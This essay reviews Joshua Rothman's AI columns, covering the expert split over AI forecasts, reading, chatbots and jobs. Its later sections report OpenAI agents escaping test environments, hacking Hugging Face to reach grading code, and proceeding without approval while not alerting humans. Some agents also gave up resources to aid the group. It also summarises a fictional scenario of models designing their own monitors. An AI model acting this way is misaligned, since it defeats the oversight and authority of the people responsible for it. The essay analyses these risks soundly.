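Rothman attributes the whole split to differing world views. Broadly, he associates the expectation of rapid change with the West Coast and the A.I. industry, and resistance to it with the East Coast and the academy. Both camps describe the gap in similar terms: Narayanan and Kapoor write of "deep differences in worldviews," and the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls the disagreement "paradigmatic." The geography fits the three people he interviewed, but not Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal who recommended the scenario, or LeCun,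 who was unworried while working at Meta. It also doesn't help us decide who is right. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* offers a more useful contrast, a factual one that evidence could eventually settle. In the scenario, superintelligence emerges from a fairly isolated laboratory, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think that progress needs constant feedback from use in the real world.

The case for accusing Rothman of false balance, which means presenting two positions as evenly matched when the evidence strongly favours one, is weak because nobody had decisive evidence about machines that didn't exist. His choice of the pair is easier to criticise. Narayanan and Kapoor object in their guide that only "in the Silicon Valley bubble" would their view be considered skeptical, since they compare A.I. with electricity on the first page. They were also describing the outcome they considered the median.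 The scenario is set in the single year its authors thought likeliest, but their own medians ranged from 2028 to 2031. Rothman was therefore comparing the middle of one group's expectations with the fast side of the other's, and neither forecast represents people who think A.I. will matter much less than electricity did. The framing was common, and Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) discussed the same pair within a week.

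### Divided experts

Rothman thinks the division does harm, because officials who hear two opposed groups of experts can dismiss both and do nothing. His example is a clause in the budget bill that the House of Representatives had just passed, which would have stopped states from regulating A.I. for ten years. He wants specialists to reach a consensus that everyone else can act on.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider agreement among experts unlikely. They also think compromise is "unlikely to work" because a defence against one danger can make another worse. Limiting powerful models to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power. Making the models widely available would spread that power, but it might release something nobody can control.

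Later events count partly against Rothman's diagnosis. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause, although the experts still disagreed. President Trump tried another route that December, ordering the Justice Department to challenge state A.I. laws in court. In November 2025, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published a joint statement with Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both sides agreed that alignment is unsolved, that current A.I. should not control critical systems, that developers should have to be open about their safety measures, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

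This was close to what Rothman had asked for, but it doesn't seem to have led to federal action. In 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that even where the two camps agree, "we are yet to see concrete federal action." They blame decades of accumulated procedure and too many people who can block action. Officials evidently have reasons for doing nothing besides disagreement among experts, though that disagreement may give them an excuse.

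### The cognitive factory

Rothman tries to combine the reports in the image of a well-run "cognitive factory," where machines do much of the thinking and people keep the work safe. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly note that factory workers now spend much of their time watching automated lines, programming robots, checking quality and dealing with breakdowns. They expect other jobs to change in the same way. The image is attractive partly because it gives ordinary people an active role in dealing with A.I.

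But a factory depends on inspectors who can tell good products from bad ones fast enough to keep up with the line. Inspection fails in *AI 2027* because people can't keep up with Agent-3, the older models can't understand Agent-4, and Agent-5 largely designs the monitoring system meant to watch it. Rothman's factory image assumes that inspection works, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's position on the main point in dispute. They warn in their guide that mixing the two views may produce an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge," as Rothman's image does.

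Rothman could reply that some safeguards work without understanding. A guard on a metal press protects the operator's hands whether or not he knows any metallurgy, and an A.I. with no connection to a power station can't easily misuse it, however strange its reasoning. Both camps accept this for today's systems. In their joint statement in Asterisk, they call for controls that would work even if alignment fails. Kokotajlo's side expects such controls to fail too as systems become increasingly superhuman, and even in July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of enclosures that LeCun called leaky. In the scenario, OpenBrain has also put Agent-4 in charge of the company's cybersecurity. Rothman might fairly say that a well-run factory wouldn't let a machine control its own safeguards. But the image of the factory leaves out competition, and managers with a competitor two months behind them have a strong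 reason to allow it.

Rothman concludes that "we'll always be in charge." This is right as a moral claim. If officials let a program decide the length of prison sentences, an example he gave on the radio, they made that choice and can't blame the software. But as a claim about control it is a prediction, and people can be responsible for what they no longer control. A driver who falls asleep is responsible for the crash because he stopped steering. The six committee members who vote to keep using Agent-4 are likewise responsible for what follows, but by 2028 the authorities almost always do what Agent-5 recommends and could not easily do otherwise. Readers will probably find Rothman's sentence reassuring because they take it as a promise that people will stay in control, which he hasn't shown. In 2023 he had said only that we can "hopefully" control what we build.

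The best defence of his reading is that, as he points out, the scenario depends on human decisions. OpenBrain's leaders choose to automate their research and keep their best models secret. Because America is winning, the President turns down a Chinese offer to pause. The committee could have gone back to Agent-3, and even in December 2027 people could probably still shut the AI down. It was useful to tell readers in May 2025 that people were making these decisions, because those readers were well placed to want different ones.

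Kokotajlo's team has since written a more hopeful story on the same principle. Rodriguez and Cox describe *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), in which the United States and China make a deal both can verify, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040, after a decade of careful work on alignment. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips and locate all existing ones, so that neither would have to trust the other. Both stories support the claim that people are in charge now, but *AI 2027* disputes that they "always" are, because after a certain point in the story no human decision makes any difference.

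### The forecasts in 2026

Neither group has given up its view. Kokotajlo and his colleagues pushed their dates back in 2025 and then brought them forward again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using A.I. to write software. The team's later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that progress has run at about 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. It counts the chapter on China's awakening as more of a miss, since Beijing does not appear to have merged its A.I. projects. All the team's dates now assume that nobody slows A.I. development down.

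Kapoor and Narayanan still forecast that A.I. will affect jobs slowly, citing average economic growth and American unemployment below five per cent. They accept that A.I. may temporarily upset the balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity, leaving schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. The economic figures do little to show which forecast is right, because both groups had agreed that A.I. would behave like a normal technology until it could match the best humans at practically everything.

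Recursive self-improvement would be a better test. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect it to produce superintelligence, because a system can't remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. But they concede in a footnote to their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if somebody achieves it. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo estimates that A.I. makes software engineers at the leading companies about twice as fast, and that an automated coder would correspond to making them about twenty times as fast. He thinks the extra speed doubles roughly every five months. If that rate held, engineers would reach the twentyfold level in a little under two years.

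## June 2025 to 2026: Culture, disobedient agents and jobs

In May 2025 Rothman had written about what A.I. might do by 2030. *What's Happening to Reading?*, his column of 17 June, is about a change already under way. He opens by asking what we read and why, questions that he says weren't urgent a few decades ago, when reading was "an unremarkable activity." The column cites figures that jsr6720 copied out, with a short comment, in *2000 words on people not reading as much*. Over about a decade, the share of American adults who read at least one book a year fell from 55 to 48 per cent, and the share of thirteen-year-olds who read for fun almost every day fell from 27 to 14 per cent.

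A.I. can't have caused much of the decline in reading, because the figures run only to about 2023 and ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022. People were already reading less when chatbots became an easier alternative. The blogger thinks it's unfair to compare life before and after electronics, since people used to read because they had little else to do. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain a decline that began after most people had electronics.

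Rothman then asks readers to suppose that text becomes fluid. People will often ask for a shorter version of a book or turn it into a podcast, and will easily feel that they know it. Reading the original will take deliberate effort. Cultural Snow's *About (the end of?) reading* (2025) quotes the passage, in which Rothman expects the few who still read originals to have insights and experiences that others miss. But he expects that being well read will largely stop counting as a sign of education or intelligence. He imagines that some writers may write in styles meant to deter automated reading.

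He also sees a problem with relying on A.I. to read for us. A.I. "reads, but is not a reader," because it has no motives, and what it finds in a text depends on what people ask it. So it is useful only where there is a culture of reading, which it can't supply and may be weakening. If he is right, the damage would be easy to miss at first, because people who had already read a great deal would still ask good questions and get good summaries. The trouble would appear among younger people who had never learned what to ask.

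### Mornings with a chatbot

Two months later, Rothman (2025) used his own habits as evidence in *A.I. Is Coming for Culture*, which RealClearBooks listed on 29 August. He describes getting up before dawn to have an hour alone and often losing it to Reddit, YouTube and clips of films he hasn't seen. He compares this to walking into a cobweb in a dark basement. We come to care about whatever we bump into, and now the webs come from machines that corporations own. Readers can therefore see who might be responsible for these webs, unlike the spiders' webs in the profile of Hinton.

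One morning in 2024, Rothman told Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that he was finally making progress on an article. Claude congratulated him and asked what had helped. He didn't want a writing coach, so he put the phone down and began marking up a draft. He kept chatting on other mornings, about tariffs, crime on the subway and dark matter, and asked Perplexity, an A.I. search service, for the news. Its short summaries seldom tempted him to read further, and he picked up a book. "It turned out that A.I. could be boring," he writes, a quality he had missed in technology.

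In June he feared nearly the opposite. Here the chatbot displaces the endless feed and books benefit, much as the blogger's bored readers once turned to books. But the chatbot's dullness depends on how companies designed it, and a company that earns more when people stay has a reason to make it less dull.

He also used NotebookLM, a Google tool that turns documents into a podcast with two artificial hosts. They couldn't make him care about scientific papers, but he enjoyed hearing them discuss articles he had half forgotten, which helped him revisit ideas he might now revise. He admits their praise for his unfinished memoir was gratifying at first.

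The longest experiment takes place at the Whitney Museum in New York. Rothman had given ChatGPT his wife's dissertation on Nabokov and her essay on sacred art, and he asked it aloud what she would make of the paintings. It offered platitudes. He then typed a careful prompt about Edward Hopper's *Second Story Sunlight*, in which two women sit on a balcony, and got a short essay on light that works like grace, which he thought was "not bad." When he showed his wife the picture at home, she called it disturbing, partly took the word back, and noticed that the women seem to be in two different houses and that the younger one seems to be performing for somebody. Rothman concludes that real people "never say quite what you expect."

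It's a lovely ending, but the comparison isn't fair. He asked his wife an open question, but he had told ChatGPT to consider the women's ages and the painting's spiritual side, and to filter its thoughts through an essay she had already published, so it had little chance to surprise him.

### What one user can show

Rothman found a chatbot dull enough to put down, which shows that chatbots don't always hook their users. His experience can't show how common this is, or even that chatbots freed up his mornings. He says the rest of the internet was losing its appeal around the same time, as machine-made "slop" spread across it. He is also an unusual user, because he has a draft to mark up early in the morning.

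Last Week's New Yorker Review (2025), a newsletter that assesses each issue of the magazine, is surprised by how much of the essay is about frustration with banality, and likes the essay more for that. The reviewer gathers that Rothman expects people who try A.I. tools to see clearly where they should and shouldn't use them, but doubts they will, given what happened with social media. Rothman's opening pages support this doubt, since he kept scrolling even though he had known for years that it wasted his mornings.

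In September the literary magazine n+1 attacked what it calls the "AI-and-I essay," in which a writer begins in dismay, tries a chatbot, finds it impressive and ends up resigned. *Large Language Muddle* (2025), an editorial that the website Truthdig reprinted, includes Rothman's essay from April among its examples. In that essay he had ChatGPT complete a tedious personal-finance task and thought, "It's here." The editors complain that such writers defend people only by listing their weaknesses, as when Rothman writes that human reading "involves finitude." They think resignation helps the companies that present A.I. as inevitable, and they want writers and editors to refuse it.

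The museum scene partly answers them, because Rothman values his wife's reply for its close attention, which is hardly a weakness. The charge of resignation is harder to answer. It also concerns evidence, since a person trying out a product learns what it does for a customer but very little about who should control it.

### Art and the shared world

Rothman relies more on other people when he discusses the wider effects on art. The makers of "AI OR DIE," a sketch-comedy series, told him that A.I. tools costing a couple of hundred dollars a month let them film ideas they could never have produced before. They started in traditional filmmaking and credit any advantage they have to that background: "we speak the language of film." Like the summaries he discussed in June, the tools work best for people who learned the craft without them.

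Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality who works at Microsoft, described a bleaker possibility. Fixed works might give way to songs and videos that a machine makes up on the spot to have a particular effect on one person. They could all come from a single "A.I. hub," whose owners would pay no artists and have extraordinary influence over their audience. Some fellow listeners might be fake, to make a private experience feel shared. Lanier wasn't predicting this, and hoped that naming it would make it less likely.

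The film-maker Daniel Kwan, who co-directed *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, connects culture to larger dangers. He told Rothman that societies depend on trust and that shared stories built much of it. He mimed a game of Jenga in which we keep pulling blocks from the foundation to build higher. He would curtail the use of A.I. in film until people can reliably identify fake images. Of all the current crises, he would fix communication and trust first, because "if we don't fix that, we can't fix anything else." Kwan offers no measurements, but his point also matters for existential threats. Rothman had wanted experts to agree so that everyone else could act, which works only if people believe the experts.

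Rothman himself is calmer. He writes that culture is "usually additive rather than zero-sum." People still read Jane Austen, he notes, and A.I., which learns from old data, makes old ideas newly available. This is in some tension with the June prediction that few people would read originals. New forms can exist alongside old ones, but people's time is limited, as his lost mornings show.

After leaving Kwan, Rothman watches people browsing notebooks in a stationery shop and writes that "we're all deciding how we want the story to turn out." This is a gentler form of his claim in May that we'll always be in charge. Lanier had just told him that apps might move toward automated culture even for people who don't want it, and buying a notebook wouldn't prevent that.

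### Agents that went too far

The essay presents the danger of machines escaping control only as fiction. Rothman gave ChatGPT his profile of Hinton and asked for fan fiction about its characters. The invented Hinton stands on a dock at night and tells the machine, "I'm not afraid of you." Unlike the real Hinton, he fears only human flaws. The story then becomes a thriller about a dangerous model that escapes control. Rothman did not find it thrilling, which relieved him as a writer. He wondered whether a system with no body or instinct for self-preservation could write suspense.

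Real agents escaped control in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, an online hub for A.I. models and data. Investigators later found that more than a thousand OpenAI agents had got out of closed test environments over several months.

The incident also counts against the n+1 editors and others who had expected progress to stall. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist formerly at Meta, said that OpenAI's test was normal but that the models had become more capable. Open Questions had run a sceptical column in August 2025, *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, but it expressed the doubts of Cal Newport, who was standing in for Rothman.

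By 20 November 2026 Rothman had published *Can A.I. "Go Rogue"?* and *Will A.I. Still Take Our Jobs?* The first title refers to the idea of an escaped model, which had earlier appeared in a chatbot's thriller. The New Yorker Radio Hour's *Kevin Roose on a Year of A.I. Boom and Backlash* recommends both columns to listeners as further reading.

Much of that year's argument was about what "rogue" means. It can mean that a system has developed its own hostile aims, or only that it has gone far beyond what its makers allowed. In *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, said the agent had "not gone rogue." OpenAI had set it a test of hacking ability, and it cheated by going after the answers. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the word fitted if it meant unintended behaviour rather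 than malicious goals. He also denied that the agent had simply followed orders, because hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to do the task.

Both men spoke in July, and investigators' later findings favour Hobbhahn. According to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026), the agents already had a way to cheat on the test. Most of those that broke into Hugging Face were looking for the source code of the software that would grade them. So the test still explains what they were after, as Woodward thought, but not everything they did. Their motives varied and were sometimes unclear. Some noted that no human had approved their actions and carried on anyway. At most six considered alerting a person, and none did.

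People who had warned about A.I. for years saw the attack as confirmation. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, found the agents more worrying the more he learned about them. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover." Kokotajlo had expected the agents to be selfish and to inform on one another, and he was surprised that some gave up their remaining computing resources to help the group. *AI 2027*, in which copies of a model protect themselves as a group, was closer to what happened than his expectation was.

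The incident strongly supports the warning that capable agents may take access nobody gave them. It is weaker evidence that such agents would try to rule us, since most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face were searching for grading software. OpenAI had also loosened its usual safeguards for the test, and Stephen Casper of Harvard thought it had not isolated or monitored the agents well.

Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, argues that talk of an A.I. civilisation and a conspiracy distracts from such human failures. In her view, words like "wanting" carry unstated assumptions about sentience. She is right to hold the company responsible, but that doesn't make the agents less dangerous. We can describe what they did without any of those words, because the transcripts show that the agents wrote that they lacked approval and then went ahead.

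Rothman had become more careful with such language by June 2025, when he called A.I. "unmotivated" and wrote that its interests depend on the questions people ask. That description fits a chatbot, which waits for the next question, better than it fits agents, which can work unsupervised for long periods. These agents later did things nobody had requested. Rothman could not have learned this from using A.I. at home, because investigators had to read the transcripts to discover it.

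### Jobs

Fear of unemployment can distract from the risk of catastrophe. In The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), a journalist recalls meeting Soares in May 2026. Soares was baffled that more reporters weren't covering the threat to humanity's survival. The journalist didn't write about it either, partly because mass unemployment seemed more pressing, and returned to the subject only after the attack.

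Rothman had set both aside in the culture essay. He listed jobs among the familiar practical questions, to which answers "will come with time," and said that the story of A.I. was also moral and spiritual. But some workers had already settled part of the jobs question. The n+1 editors point out that Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from replacing them with A.I. or making them use it. Latif Nasser, a host of the radio show "Radiolab," told Rothman that using A.I. in its offices would be "like crossing a picket line." On the radio in April 2025, Rothman had urged teachers and parents to claim this kind of say. The screenwriters' success may be hard to copy because, as the editors concede, film is far more unionised than the media or universities are ever likely to be.
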